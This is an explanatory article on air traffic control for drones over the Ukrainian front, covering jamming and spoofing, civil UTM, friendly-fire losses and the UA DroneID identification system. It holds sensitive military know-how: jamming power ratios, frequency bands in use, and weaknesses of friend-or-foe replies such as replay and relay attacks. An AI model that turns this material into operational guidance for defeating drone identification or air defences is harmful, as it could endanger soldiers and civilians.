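# Air traffic control for drones in contested airspace, and the shift from human operators to autonomous decisions

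## What do contested airspace and drone air traffic control mean?

Contested airspace is airspace in which an opponent can jam, deceive or shoot down aircraft, so that no side controls it safely. A current example is the sky over the front in Ukraine, where neither side has air superiority and small drones do much of the work that aircraft and artillery did in earlier wars. Thousands of drones fly each day along a front of about 1,200 kilometres, according to The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). Drone air traffic control is a loose name for any arrangement that keeps drones from colliding or from being jammed or shot down by their own side. The underlying task is called deconfliction, which means coordinating the place, time and frequency of flights, fire and jamming so that they do not harm each other.

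The demand for such a system comes from the volume of drone traffic. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army Research Centre study by Molloy that draws on 38 interviews, estimates that Ukraine alone used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of casualties caused by drones at under 10 per cent in 2022 and above 70 per cent in 2025.

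### The drones at the front

The most common armed drone is the FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small aircraft whose pilot watches its camera feed through goggles. It often carries an explosive charge and flies into its target. Molloy reports that Ukrainian companies were building 4.5 million a year by 2025.

Reconnaissance drones find targets. Commercial quadcopters such as the Chinese Mavic hover near the front line and let gunners correct their fire, while fixed-wing aircraft such as the Ukrainian Shark-M or the Russian Orlan-10 watch wider areas. Some drones also serve as radio relays for units on the ground, so losing one aircraft can cut radio contact with several others.

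Bomber drones are heavy multirotors that drop munitions and return, mostly at night. They also lay mines and carry food and ammunition to trenches that trucks cannot reach. Molloy gives their payload as up to 15 kilograms, while Kostiuk and colleagues give 20 to 40, possibly because they had different models in mind. A bomber that makes several trips a night flies over its own side's positions on the way out and back each time.

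Interceptor drones destroy other drones in flight. They cost between $1,000 and $5,000, while an air-defence missile can cost hundreds of thousands or more. They also create a new hazard for friendly aircraft, because an interceptor crew has to pick out a hostile drone among many similar ones. Long-range strike drones are in effect cheap cruise missiles. Russia's Geran-2, its version of the Iranian Shahed-136, and Ukraine's Liutyi fly hundreds of kilometres to hit power stations, refineries and air bases. Ukrainian launches of long-range drones rose from 110 in January 2024 to 7,000 by March 2026, according to Molloy.

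### Three signals, and how an opponent attacks them

Most of these aircraft depend on a control link that carries the operator's commands, a video link that sends back the camera picture on a separate channel, and satellite navigation, usually GPS. Electronic warfare (EW) is the use of radio signals to detect, block or deceive an opponent's equipment, and the defence against this. Against drones, it mostly means jamming, which drowns out a signal with a stronger one, and spoofing, which sends false navigation signals so that a drone miscalculates its position.

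Jamming depends on how strong the jammer's signal is at the receiver compared with the signal it is trying to block. For the control link, the receiver is on the drone, which favours the defender. Radio power falls roughly with the square of distance in open air, so if the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer is 200 metres from it, the jammer's signal arrives about 2,500 times stronger for the same transmitting power. A jammer small enough to fit in a soldier's backpack can therefore be useful. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* puts the range of jamming antennas that radiate in all directions at 200 to 300 metres; antennas that concentrate their power in a narrow beam reach several kilometres, but the crew must know where to point them. A drone that loses its control link crashes, hovers, lands or flies home, depending on its settings.

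The video link runs the other way, from the drone to the pilot, so a jammer has to overwhelm the pilot's receiver. A jammer beside the target may be too far from that receiver to drown out the signal. If the jamming does succeed, the drone still obeys commands, but the pilot loses the camera view and an FPV drone usually misses. Opponents can also intercept older analogue video. One of Molloy's interviewees described tuning a portable receiver to a hostile drone's frequency and watching where it was heading.

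Satellite navigation is the weakest of these signals because it comes from orbit, and civil GPS is unencrypted. A jammed receiver reports no position, so the drone falls back on its pilot's eyes or on motion sensors whose errors grow with time. A spoofed receiver reports a wrong position without warning, and the drone may leave its route or "return home" to the wrong place. An FPV pilot who steers by camera can often ignore both jamming and spoofing, but either can determine whether a long-range strike drone completes its mission when nobody is watching its video. Kostiuk and colleagues report that better Russian navigation hardware has pushed EW crews towards spoofing. In a related attack, an opponent forges commands on the control link. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) lists loss of synchronisation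 and attempted takeover among the effects.

Drone makers respond by moving to new frequencies. Ukrainska Pravda reports that in one sector, a fifth of Russian drones used frequencies between 400 and 490 megahertz, nearly a third used 720 to 1,020, and the rest used frequencies above 2,100. Jammers then have to cover more of the spectrum. Broadband jamming covers a wide range at once, but it interferes with every nearby signal in that range, including friendly ones.

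Radio jammers cannot affect fibre-optic drones, which carry commands and video over a thin cable that unwinds as they fly. Their typical range in January 2026 was 15 to 25 kilometres, with some reports of up to 65. The spool makes the drone heavier and slower, and the cable snags on trees. Friendly soldiers with shotguns can still shoot these drones down by mistake, so an army that flew only fibre-optic drones would still need deconfliction.

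### Controllers' voices and shared flight plans

Conventional air traffic control depends on controllers and pilots talking to each other. An airliner's crew files a flight plan, and its transponder reports the aircraft's identity and height. A controller on the ground watches the traffic on a screen and tells pilots by radio what height, heading and speed to keep, so that aircraft stay a set distance apart. This works for limited numbers of large aircraft but would not work for small drones, whose daily flights in the United States could one day number in the millions, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator.

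The FAA's alternative is unmanned aircraft system traffic management, or UTM, a framework of automated services for flights below 400 feet (about 120 metres). NASA conceived it in 2013, and the FAA's *UTM ConOps v2* (2020) sets out how it should work. Before take-off, an operator divides the planned route into blocks of airspace, each with an entry time and an exit time. A service supplier, typically a private company, compares these blocks with other operators' plans. Two flights conflict only if their blocks overlap in both space and time, so an operator can resolve a conflict by changing the route, height or departure time. The supplier then shares the plan with other suppliers in its network. During the flight, it can compare the drone's reported position with the planned blocks, and it warns others if the drone leaves them.

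The FAA sets the rules and publishes restrictions but does not direct individual drones. Its current web page, *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)*, describes the main means of communication as data exchange between automated systems, "not voice communications between pilots and air traffic controllers". Becker and Schalk (2023) explain in *Towards Robust and Efficient Communications for Urban Air Mobility* that remote pilots could not react fast enough to avoid collisions in dense traffic, so the system has to rely on conflict-free routes prepared in advance.

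Drone air traffic control is unfinished even in peacetime. The FAA has begun to accept companies as providers of pre-flight deconfliction. But Part 108, the general US rule for routine flights beyond the operator's sight, was still under government review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026).

Armies have traditionally used a coarser method, separating airspace users by height, area and time. A headquarters may set a dividing altitude, with helicopters and small drones below it and jets above. It may close a block of sky over an artillery battery to keep aircraft out of the path of the shells, or open a route for twenty minutes. Staff officers collect requests, often a day ahead, and issue the result as an order to pilots and air-defence crews. The air-defence crews also have standing instructions on when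 they may fire. This system suits sorties planned the day before, but an FPV crew that spots a vehicle and launches within minutes cannot wait for the next day's order. A dividing altitude also helps little when most of the drones over the front, friendly and hostile, fly below it.

### What a wartime system would have to do

A drone traffic system for contested airspace would need five functions. Civil UTM has a rough counterpart for all of them except the fourth.

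1. Knowing who is flying. Commanders, gunners and jammer crews need to know which drones are friendly and roughly where they are. The civil counterpart is Remote ID, a radio signal that works like a number plate.
2. Planning routes. The system has to keep friendly drones clear of each other, of friendly fire and jamming, and as far as possible of the enemy's. One drone maker told Molloy that on deep strikes this planning, down to terrain and altitude at each critical point, matters more than the drone.
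3. Reserving corridors. A corridor is a route that a friendly drone has to itself for a set time, while nearby units hold their fire and jamming. UTM has "volume reservations", but they do nearly the opposite: they warn drones about a block of air where, say, police or rescue crews are at work, and an operator who judges it safe may fly through anyway.
4. Telling jammers and guns to hold. The message has to reach every crew along the route and name the frequencies to leave clear. It also has to expire on time, because a crew that holds too long has no defence against the next hostile drone.
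5. Handling lost links. UTM operators can file in advance what their drone will do if its control link fails, and the service supplier warns the neighbours. At the front, a drone that turns for home on its own may arrive over friendly guns unannounced.

The resemblance to UTM helps in drawing up such a list, but it is misleading about how hard the list is to carry out. UTM depends on cooperative users, working navigation and the open broadcasting of position, and war undermines all three.

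Sharing flight plans protects a drone only from others that share theirs. Becker and Schalk list this as a drawback of cooperative collision avoidance even over a peaceful city, and US regulators face a similar problem with light aircraft that do not broadcast their position. The Part 108 proposal would require drones to detect such aircraft only in certain busy airspace and over the most densely populated areas. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, a think-tank commentary from August 2026, criticises this limit. Over a front line, much of the traffic belongs to an enemy who will never file a plan and who benefits from appearing friendly, so airspace that looks empty on the shared map may still contain aircraft.

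Navigation failures are harder to notice. UTM's blocks of airspace depend on each drone knowing its own position, so the FAA concept allows smaller blocks for aircraft that navigate accurately. Under heavy jamming, the blocks would have to be larger, and fewer flights would fit in the same airspace. Spoofing is worse, because a drone may report that it is inside its corridor when it is a kilometre outside, over an air-defence battery that has no orders to hold fire.

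Open broadcasting would be the most dangerous civilian practice to carry over to a war zone. Remote ID broadcasts a drone's identity, position, speed and height at regular intervals, and Sharifi and colleagues call it "highly unsecured". Anyone in range with a suitable receiver can read the signal. This is intended in a city, but at the front it would give the enemy a list of targets. Russia already uses satellites to locate Ukrainian radio transmitters, including jammers, and can relay the coordinates in near real time, Ukrainska Pravda reports. A wartime system has to give friendly gunners a drone's position without revealing it to anyone else, over radio channels that the enemy is trying to block.

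### In, on and out of the loop

Lost links affect both traffic control and who decides on a strike. An armed drone that loses contact with its operator must either abandon its mission or continue without them. Three terms describe how much control a person keeps over the decision to strike.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each strike. A typical example is an FPV pilot who picks out a vehicle and flies the drone into it. A human is still in the loop if the pilot chooses the vehicle and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, which is called terminal guidance. In early 2026, Kostiuk and colleagues wrote that software in Ukraine generally sped up navigation and target identification, while people kept control of lethal decisions.

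A human on the loop can only supervise the weapon and stop it. The Phalanx gun on many warships works this way in its automatic mode. It detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot, and the crew can switch it off.

When a human is out of the loop, nobody takes part in the strike after launch. The standard example is Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives on the source. Its crew chooses the area and the kind of target but not the particular radar. A fully autonomous weapon usually means one that selects and attacks targets without further human action after being activated.

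The distinction between a human on the loop and a human out of the loop is less firm than the terms suggest, because a supervisor needs a working link to the drone. If an opponent jams that link and the drone's software allows it to continue, the supervisor can no longer stop the attack.

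## Why do armies jam and shoot down their own drones?

Over the front, friendly jammers can cut a drone's link as easily as hostile ones, and its own side's gunners and interceptor crews sometimes shoot it down. Soldiers and engineers blame a mix of causes: the two armies' drones share frequencies, people on the ground often cannot tell whose drone is overhead, units do not know each other's flight plans, and they may set aside whatever they had agreed when an attack is incoming.

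### Shared frequencies

Many of the large reconnaissance drones on both sides of the war in Ukraine use the same frequencies, according to Dimko Zhluktenko, a drone pilot in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces whose unit had been hit by friendly jamming. "When friendly EW tries to jam Zala, it also jams Shark," he told Business Insider, referring to a Russian and a Ukrainian drone (Baker, *Ukraine's electronic warfare fight against Russian drones is so chaotic*). The newest Shark has a range of about 420 kilometres, so on a single mission it may pass jammers belonging to several brigades that don't know about the flight.

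Crowding makes it hard for armies to avoid jamming and shooting down their own drones. Zhluktenko said that more than 60 drones might be in the air over one mile of front. That must describe a busy moment in a busy sector, since the same density along the whole front would mean about 45,000 drones in the air at once. Still, there are so few usable frequencies that pilots sometimes see an enemy drone's video on their own screens without trying to.

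A friendly jammer can do a lot of damage because it is often much closer to the drone than the pilot is. Since radio power falls with the square of distance, the strength of the jamming at the drone, relative to the control signal, is:

(jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (pilot's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

If the two transmitters are equally powerful, and the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone while the friendly jammer is 1 kilometre away, the jamming reaches the drone 10², or 100, times as strong as the pilot's commands. A broadband jammer spreads its power over a wider band, so less of it lands on any one channel. If that band is 20 times as wide as the pilot's channel, a twentieth of the power lands on the channel, and the jamming is still five times as strong as the commands.

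Hills, directional antennas and frequency-hopping links all change these numbers, sometimes by a lot. The pilot is still usually at a disadvantage because drone crews tend to work some way behind the front, while many friendly jammers protect the trenches ahead of them. The control signal has already weakened by the time the drone passes over those jammers.

### Whose drone is it?

Infantry often hear a drone before they see it, but they can rarely tell from the sound whose it is, and a radio detector may not help. In The Ukrainian Week's *Viktor Taran Head of the Kruk Drone Operator Training Centre*, Taran, who runs the Ukrainian school for drone pilots, compares transmitters to human voices. Sophisticated equipment can recognise a particular voice as friendly or hostile. Simpler detectors only register that something is transmitting on a given frequency, so the soldier has to work out whose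 drone it is.

Some soldiers jam or shoot at drones without waiting to work out whose they are. Business Insider's *Soldiers in Ukraine panic and jam everything* links the problem to troops with little technical expertise. "They literally click all of the frequencies to be jammed because they're scared," Zhluktenko said in that earlier interview. Another Ukrainian operator, who spoke anonymously, told Business Insider that soldiers sometimes try to shoot down every drone they see.

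A soldier in a trench who jams an unidentified drone may be panicking, but the choice is still reasonable. Suppose the soldier considers letting a hostile drone through 100 times worse than losing a friendly one. Jamming is then the better choice whenever the chance that the drone is hostile is above about 1 per cent. The soldier also loses little by making a mistake, because the friendly drone usually belongs to another unit.

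Interceptor pilots have more reason to hesitate. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, says that they have very little time to identify a target and that some of the friendly drones they might hit cost up to $300,000. According to 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs*, he added that pilots often hold back from attacking an unfamiliar aircraft in case it belongs to one of Ukraine's intelligence services, though it may be a hostile drone on its way home. Poor identification therefore leads crews to destroy some friendly drones and let some hostile ones go. Ordering crews to be more careful reduces the first error but increases the second, and ordering them to be less careful does the reverse.

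### Corridors by group chat

Crews could avoid many of these mistakes if they knew in advance who was flying where. Before Ukraine introduced secure identification for its drones, units often coordinated in chats, according to dev.ua's *Aerorazvodka and Cossack Labs presented UA DroneID*. "Our drone guys ask us not to touch certain frequencies," one Ukrainian jammer operator told Euromaidan Press, adding that his crew leaves them alone.

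To reserve a whole corridor this way, a drone crew needs little more than a phone and a group that the right people have joined. In outline, the exchange would run like this:

1. The crew posts the type of drone, the take-off time, the route and the frequencies to leave clear.
2. Jammer and air-defence crews along the route reply that they will hold.
3. The pilot launches once the replies are in, and posts again if the route or timing changes.
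4. When the drone has landed or struck its target, the crew posts a final message and the others go back to jamming and shooting as usual.

Every step can fail. The group may not include the infantry squad with a portable jammer, or the brigade next door whose sector the drone will cross on its way back. If one jammer crew does not reply, the pilot cannot know whether the crew disagrees, is under fire or has not looked at the phone. An FPV crew that has just spotted a moving vehicle may launch without waiting for a reply.

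The messages also describe the planned flight, but the jammer crew needs to know about the actual one. A pilot who stays over a target for ten extra minutes may come home after the corridor has expired, and one who forgets the final message leaves a gap in the defences. The number of messages is also a problem. If 20 crews each fly three missions an hour and post only at the start and end of each, the group receives 120 messages an hour, or one every 30 seconds, and someone has to match each of them to a map.

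Oleksii Anisimov, a Ukrainian radio engineer, argues in Novyny.LIVE's *Ukraine should modernize its electronic warfare systems* that chaotic jamming often disrupts Ukraine's own drones. He writes that even the best equipment will not fix this without a doctrine that settles who controls the jamming, how units agree on flight corridors and what information brigade commanders receive.

Russia's more centralised army once seemed better able to avoid jamming its own drones. In *Jamming*, a New York Times report from the eastern front, Gibbons-Neff and Shyvala (2024) found that poor coordination among troops had put Ukraine at a disadvantage. Ukrainian drone units each experimented with their own technology and tactics. Russia's top-down system made its fleet more predictable, but it also let Russian forces coordinate their flights with their jamming, so they could block Ukrainian drones without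 blocking their own.

More recent Russian accounts are much less flattering. Mobile fire groups, the small teams that drive around shooting at drones, often aren't told friendly flight paths and fire at anything in the air, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies* (2026). One Russian military channel predicted that units "will shoot down everything they see" and said that some groups were presenting downed Russian drones as Ukrainian ones to collect awards. Some officers reportedly put Ukrainian markings on the wreckage. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian state-backed outlet with an obvious interest in making Russian forces look disorganized, and the only photograph it describes shows a soldier with a damaged Russian Molniya drone. But the complaints come from pro-war Russian channels, which have less reason to invent them.

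### When an attack overrides the plan

A corridor depends on nearby crews holding their fire, and a crew that believes it is under attack may not. If a hostile drone enters the corridor, gunners have seconds to decide whether to shoot into airspace they had promised to leave alone. They will often shoot, and an agreement probably couldn't forbid it, because an army could not ask its soldiers to hold their fire while a drone dived on them.

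Crewed aircraft are also shot down by their own side, although they normally carry identification transponders and have crews who can answer a radio call. *Russia Shot Down Its Own Fighter Jet Over Crimea During Drone Attack* (2025) in The Moscow Times reports a claim by Ukraine's Navy, based on intercepted radio traffic, that Russian air defences over Crimea shot down one of their own Su-30SM fighters in October 2025 while trying to repel a Ukrainian drone attack. Russian authorities had not commented. Almost a year later, a Russian Su-35 fighter shot down a Russian Mi-8 transport helicopter in the Voronezh region, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Mi-8 Lost on October 1 After Being Shot Down* (2026). If even a fighter jet can be shot down by its own side during a drone attack, a quadcopter whose pilot is several kilometres away is at much greater risk.

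### How many drones fall to their own side?

Friendly jammers, air defences and interceptors accounted for up to 50 per cent of downed Ukrainian drones before the introduction of UA DroneID, a drone identification system, according to Odessa Journal's *‘Aerorozvidka’ and Cossack Labs unveil UA droneID to identify friend-or-foe*. This is the largest Ukrainian estimate, and it comes from the system's presentation at a defence exhibition in September 2025.

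This number should be treated with caution. It came with no data or method, and the system's developers benefit if the problem looks large. "Up to" means it is a maximum, perhaps from the worst sector or month. It also describes conditions around 2023, before interceptor drones were common. And it is a share of the drones that went down, not of all those that flew. If 100 drones take off and 20 go down, the claim means their own side was responsible for at most 10.

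There is better evidence that friendly fire is a serious problem than there is of its size. UNN's *Ukraine is developing UA DroneID technology* reports that Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Kateryna Chernogorenko, said identification technology would help minimise friendly fire and save more drones. ThreatCluster's *Ukrainian Forces Face Drone Losses from Friendly Fire*, a digest of press reports, cites an executive at the Ukrainian drone maker Frontline Robotics who called it a major cause of equipment loss. Neither Chernogorenko nor the executive gave a figure for the losses.

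Older estimates of total losses do not help much. *War in Ukraine*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, carries the best-known one, a 2023 estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month to Russian forces. If both that figure and the developers' 50 per cent were right, Ukraine's own side was destroying another 10,000 a month. More likely, one of the figures is too high or the total attributed to Russian forces includes drones that Ukrainian jammers brought down. EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks* recounts a Russian counter-drone unit's claim from the same period that 90 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones never reached their targets, but the unit was describing its own success, and distance and terrain accounted for some of the failures.

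Russia has a figure similar to the Ukrainian one. Samuel Bendett, an American specialist on Russian drones, passed on a statistic that friendly jamming brought down about half of Russia's drones before they reached Ukrainian positions, and he blamed poor coordination between drone operators and EW crews. Ukranews' *Every second russian drone falls due to action of "friendly" EW systems* took the statistic from Forbes. Like the Ukrainian figure, the statistic has no published method behind it, but it is a much stronger claim because it covers all drones in use, not only those that went down. It fits poorly with the New York Times account of careful Russian coordination, though both could be true of different sectors.

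Early in the war in Ukraine, units on both sides were bringing down drones flown by neighbouring units of their own army, according to DefenseMirror's *Drone Fratricide Witnessed Over Ukraine*. In April 2025 the Russian state arms company Rostec began testing a friend-or-foe device for drones, which suggests that Russian forces still had trouble recognising their own (DefenseMirror, *Rostec Begins Testing ‘Friend or Foe’ System for Drones*, 2025).

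More accurate counts of friendly losses may be impossible to get. When a drone's link fails, the pilot sees a frozen or blank screen and usually cannot tell whether the cause was a Russian jammer, a Ukrainian one, a hill or a faulty part. Where soldiers receive rewards for downed drones, as on the Russian side, some friendly losses will also be recorded as enemy ones.

### What jamming stops

Friendly jamming destroys many drones, but armies can't easily jam less because jamming is one of their main defences against hostile drones. It costs far less per target than a missile, and one transmitter can affect several drones at once.

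*Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a visit to a Ukrainian jamming position near the Belarusian border that helps protect Kyiv. The officer in charge said some Russian drones turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. By switching the jamming on and off, his unit can keep such a drone circling until it runs out of fuel. He also showed the reporters maps of Russian flight paths before and after his unit set up its equipment. The drones had begun to detour around the position, and the longer route reduces their reach.

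The broadest claim comes from Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads the electronic warfare directorate of Ukraine's Ground Forces. In Ukrinform's 2026 article *Over 50% of Russian aerial targets neutralized by EW systems*, he credits jamming with stopping more than half of Russian aerial targets. He gave no data, and he was assessing his own branch's work. He also counts drones that miss their target by a wide margin as successes, although they still come down elsewhere.

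EW crews often cannot confirm that their jamming worked. One soldier said in Ukrinform's *Electronic Warfare* that his unit could not be certain its jamming had made a Shahed miss, although intercepted video sometimes offered clues. Jamming also does not affect fibre-optic drones, which by September 2026 made up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, according to Vivdych (2026) in *20% to 70%*. Skoretskyi's figure is therefore very unlikely to apply to every type of drone.

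The "more than half" figure can be compared with daily counts for long-range drones. On 2 October 2024 Russia launched 105 Shahed-type drones. Ukraine's Air Force reported that it shot down 78 and that 23 (22 per cent) were "lost" to jamming. The Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, found that the share lost to jamming rose to 45 per cent over October and November, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*. The raids included decoys, so some of the lost aircraft may have posed little threat. Even so, these counts make "more than half" look optimistic but not absurd.

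Newer official figures are harder to use. The Air Force reported in September 2026 that it had stopped 84 per cent of Russia's jet-powered Shaheds, but NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) shows that this figure combines drones shot down with drones jammed. The highest figure comes from 7th Air Assault Corps' *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025), which claims that the Ukrainian corps suppresses up to 95 per cent of enemy drones. The corps published the claim as a tribute on the annual day of Ukraine's EW specialists, so it is best read as praise.

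Jamming less can save friendly drones, but it also lets more hostile ones through. As a cautious estimate, suppose that jamming stops 30 of 100 hostile drones approaching a sector. If a commander halves the jamming and its effect falls in proportion, 15 more will get through to the guns and interceptors, and some of those will reach soldiers or vehicles. The commander would have to save a great many friendly drones to justify jamming less.

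Anisimov's alternative is selective jamming, in which a system detects a particular drone, identifies the frequencies it uses and jams only those, leaving the rest open for Ukraine's own FPVs. This would help wherever the two sides' drones use different frequencies. It would not help a Shark that is over the same trenches as a Zala and on the same frequency, because a jammer crew that left the frequency clear for the Shark would also protect the Zala.

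## How can a jammer or gun crew tell that a drone is friendly?

A jammer crew can't tell a Ukrainian Shark from a Russian Zala by frequency, and a gunner often can't do it by eye. Crewed aircraft use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an onboard radio replies to a coded signal from its own side. Ukraine's version for drones is UA DroneID. Its main goal, according to Cossack Labs' *What is UA DroneID?*, is to reduce the number of drones lost to friendly jamming and air defence.

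### Following one query

Cossack Labs, the Ukrainian security company that designed the system's cryptography, has published several diagrams of how the parts fit together. Suppose a Ukrainian bomber drone is flying home at night towards a Gepard, a German-made anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis. The crew's radar shows that something is coming but not whose it is.

The drone carries a small identification tag. In Cossack Labs' published design, a radio called an interrogator sends the query "Introduce yourself", and the tag replies with its identifier. The interrogator then passes on the identifier and the drone's position.

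The pilot's ground station also supplies similar information, using telemetry it already receives from the drone, such as its position. Software at the station authenticates this telemetry so that the recipient can check which drone it describes and that nobody has altered it. The software then sends the telemetry to a central server. The drone doesn't have to transmit anything extra.

If Russian jamming has knocked out satellite navigation, the telemetry may contain no position or a wrong one. Direction-finders on the ground can then locate the drone by its radio signals. Each measures the direction a signal comes from, and the lines from two of them cross at the drone. The result is approximate, because an error of two degrees moves the line by about 350 metres at a distance of 10 kilometres. That may be enough to identify the drone when the radar shows two aircraft, but not when it shows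 twenty. Odessa Journal reported that more precise positioning was among the developers' next steps in 2025.

The server merges these sources and sends the result to the centres that coordinate jamming and air defence. In the data-flow diagram from Cossack Labs, the jammer sends the query "Should I suppress?", the Gepard sends "Should I destroy?", and both receive the answer "No".

Knowing whether a particular drone is friendly helps a gun crew more than a jammer crew. A gun fires at one aircraft, but a jammer affects every receiver in range that uses the jammed frequency. The jammer crew therefore needs to know whether any friendly drone nearby is using that frequency, even if the target is Russian.

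The design also includes a local cache of recent data, which a crew could presumably use if its connection failed. The data would go out of date quickly, since a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour moves more than 800 metres in 30 seconds.

### Why the reply must be signed and must change

A tag that only broadcast "I am Ukrainian" would be useless, because a Russian drone could transmit the same message. Civil drone beacons have this weakness. Kaspersky, a Russian security company that sells anti-drone equipment, points out that they use unencrypted channels, so other people can substitute false data.

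A secret password would work only until a Russian receiver recorded it. A Russian drone could then play it back. Encrypting the password would make no difference, because the drone could replay the encrypted version, which is all the interrogator checks for.

The usual solution is for the interrogator to send a new random number with every query. The tag combines that number with a secret key and sends back the result:

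reply = f(secret key, random number)

The interrogator can check that the reply fits the number it sent. Someone who records the exchange can't reuse it, because the next query will contain a different number. A well-designed function also makes it impractical to work out the key from the replies.

The two main options are for the tag and the interrogator to share a secret key, or for the tag to sign its replies with a private key that only it holds, so that others can check them with a public key. Shared keys are faster. Hulianytskyi, Ogurtsov and Korolyov, in *Development of the “friend-or-foe” identification system on the basis of programmable radiomodems*, prefer them for that reason, since a target may be within a missile battery's reach for only a few seconds. The drawback is that anyone who captures an interrogator also gets a key that can produce valid replies, whereas a public key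 can only check them.

The reply also has to be too long to guess. Hulianytskyi and colleagues at a Ukrainian cybernetics institute examined Parol-M, the IFF system that Ukraine's armed forces were using in 2023. It is a modified Soviet design from the 1980s, and Russian specialists know it in detail. An enemy had a 0.5 per cent chance of imitating a correct reply without knowing any secrets. If Russia sent 200 drones and each tried once, one would pass as friendly on average, and the chance that at least one would pass is about 63 per cent. With a 32-bit reply, the chance of a single guess succeeding falls to about one in four billion.

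Hulianytskyi and colleagues describe a relay attack, in which a hostile drone passes off a friendly drone's correct reply as its own. The hostile drone receives the query, forwards it to equipment near the friendly drone, and sends back the friendly drone's answer. A strict time limit on replies can help if the equipment is precise enough to detect the delay. If the friendly drone is 15 kilometres further away, the detour adds 30 kilometres and about 100 microseconds. The tag can also include its position in the signed reply, so that the interrogator can compare it with the aircraft's position on radar.

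### Who builds UA DroneID and who has joined

According to dev.ua, development began in 2023, after the number of drones at the front rose sharply, and the developers tested the system along the whole front that year. Cossack Labs' main partner is Aerorozvidka, a Ukrainian non-profit that develops military technology.

In April 2024 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Ministry of Digital Transformation signed a memorandum with both organisations, according to Ukrainska Pravda. The Defence Ministry said in Espreso's *Minimize "friendly fire"* (2024) that the technology had already undergone combat tests with attack drones. The developers presented it publicly in September 2025 at Defense Tech Valley, a Ukrainian defence exhibition.

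Companies, volunteers and the state share the work. Cossack Labs handles the protocol and its security, and the Defence Ministry sets the requirements. The digital ministry helps manufacturers fit the system to their drones. Aerorozvidka recruits those manufacturers. It also works with a Defence Ministry innovation centre to connect the system to DELTA, Ukraine's digital battlefield map.

More than 15 manufacturers had joined by September 2025, and several dozen more were in the process of joining. Cossack Labs' *Cybersecurity for autonomous systems in contested environments* mentions over 20 drone makers, but that figure covers the company's security work in general, so it is not an updated count of manufacturers that have joined.

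Fifteen companies would be around 3 per cent of the more than 500 that Molloy counts making FPV drones in Ukraine in 2025. Their share of drones could be much higher if the largest manufacturers joined first. But dev.ua lists only winged reconnaissance drones, bombers, interceptors, and ground and sea robots as working with the system. It does not list FPV strike drones, the most common armed type, despite the earlier tests with attack drones.

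### Did friendly fire fall by 90 per cent?

Aerorozvidka says friendly fire fell by about 90 per cent after the system was introduced. Whether this is plausible depends on which drones the figure covers.

Take 100 downed drones and accept the developers' upper estimate that 50 of them fell to their own side. If every drone carried a tag and the tags prevented 90 per cent of friendly losses, 5 of those 50 would remain. Adding the 50 drones lost to other causes gives 55 losses in all. If only some drones carry tags, the number of friendly losses is:

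50 × (1 − 0.9 × share of drones with tags)

| Share of drones with tags | Friendly losses | Other losses | All losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 40 per cent | 32 | 50 | 82 |
| All | 5 | 50 | 55 |

At 40 per cent adoption, the tags save 18 drones and reduce friendly fire by 36 per cent. This assumes that drones with and without tags were equally likely to be hit beforehand, and that the drones saved are not lost to something else on the same flight.

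The claimed 90 per cent fall in friendly fire probably applies to drones with tags, or to the units that took part in the programme, rather than to the whole army. A tag can't protect a drone that doesn't carry one, so tags alone could achieve that fall across the army only if at least 90 per cent of the drones at risk had them. That is very unlikely with 15 manufacturers out of several hundred.

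Neither dev.ua nor Odessa Journal explains how Aerorozvidka measured the fall, which units it included or whether anyone outside the project checked the result. It is also unclear whether the total number of cases fell or the number per flight, which matters because Ukraine flew far more drones in 2025 than in 2023. Units that agree to try a new identification system may also be better at telling their neighbours where they are flying, which would reduce friendly fire even without tags.

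The system could help produce better evidence, because its telemetry shows where a drone was when contact ended, and a coordination centre could compare this with the logs of nearby jammers. Published results for similar units with and without tags, counted by someone other than the developers, would be much more convincing than a single percentage. For now, it is reasonable to believe that tags save many of the drones that carry them, but not to rely on the 90 per cent figure.

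### Russian and NATO transponders

Russia is extending its aircraft IFF to drones. The transponder that Rostec began testing in April 2025 weighs at most 90 grams and answers the same ground stations as Russian military aircraft. An earlier model weighed 150 grams, according to Defense Mirror's *Rostec Unveils Miniature Drone Identification System*. Rostec's Russian press release (2025) says the newer model had passed tests for interference with the drone's other electronics, and that the company planned flight tests for that summer and a pilot batch by the end of the year.

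Rostec gives the range as 100 kilometres and the maximum height as 5 kilometres. The achievable range depends on the drone's height, because the radio signals travel roughly in straight lines and the curve of the Earth blocks them. Over flat ground, with the interrogator's antenna on a 10-metre mast, a drone 100 kilometres away would have to fly about 450 metres up to be in view. For a drone at 100 metres, the limit is about 55 kilometres.

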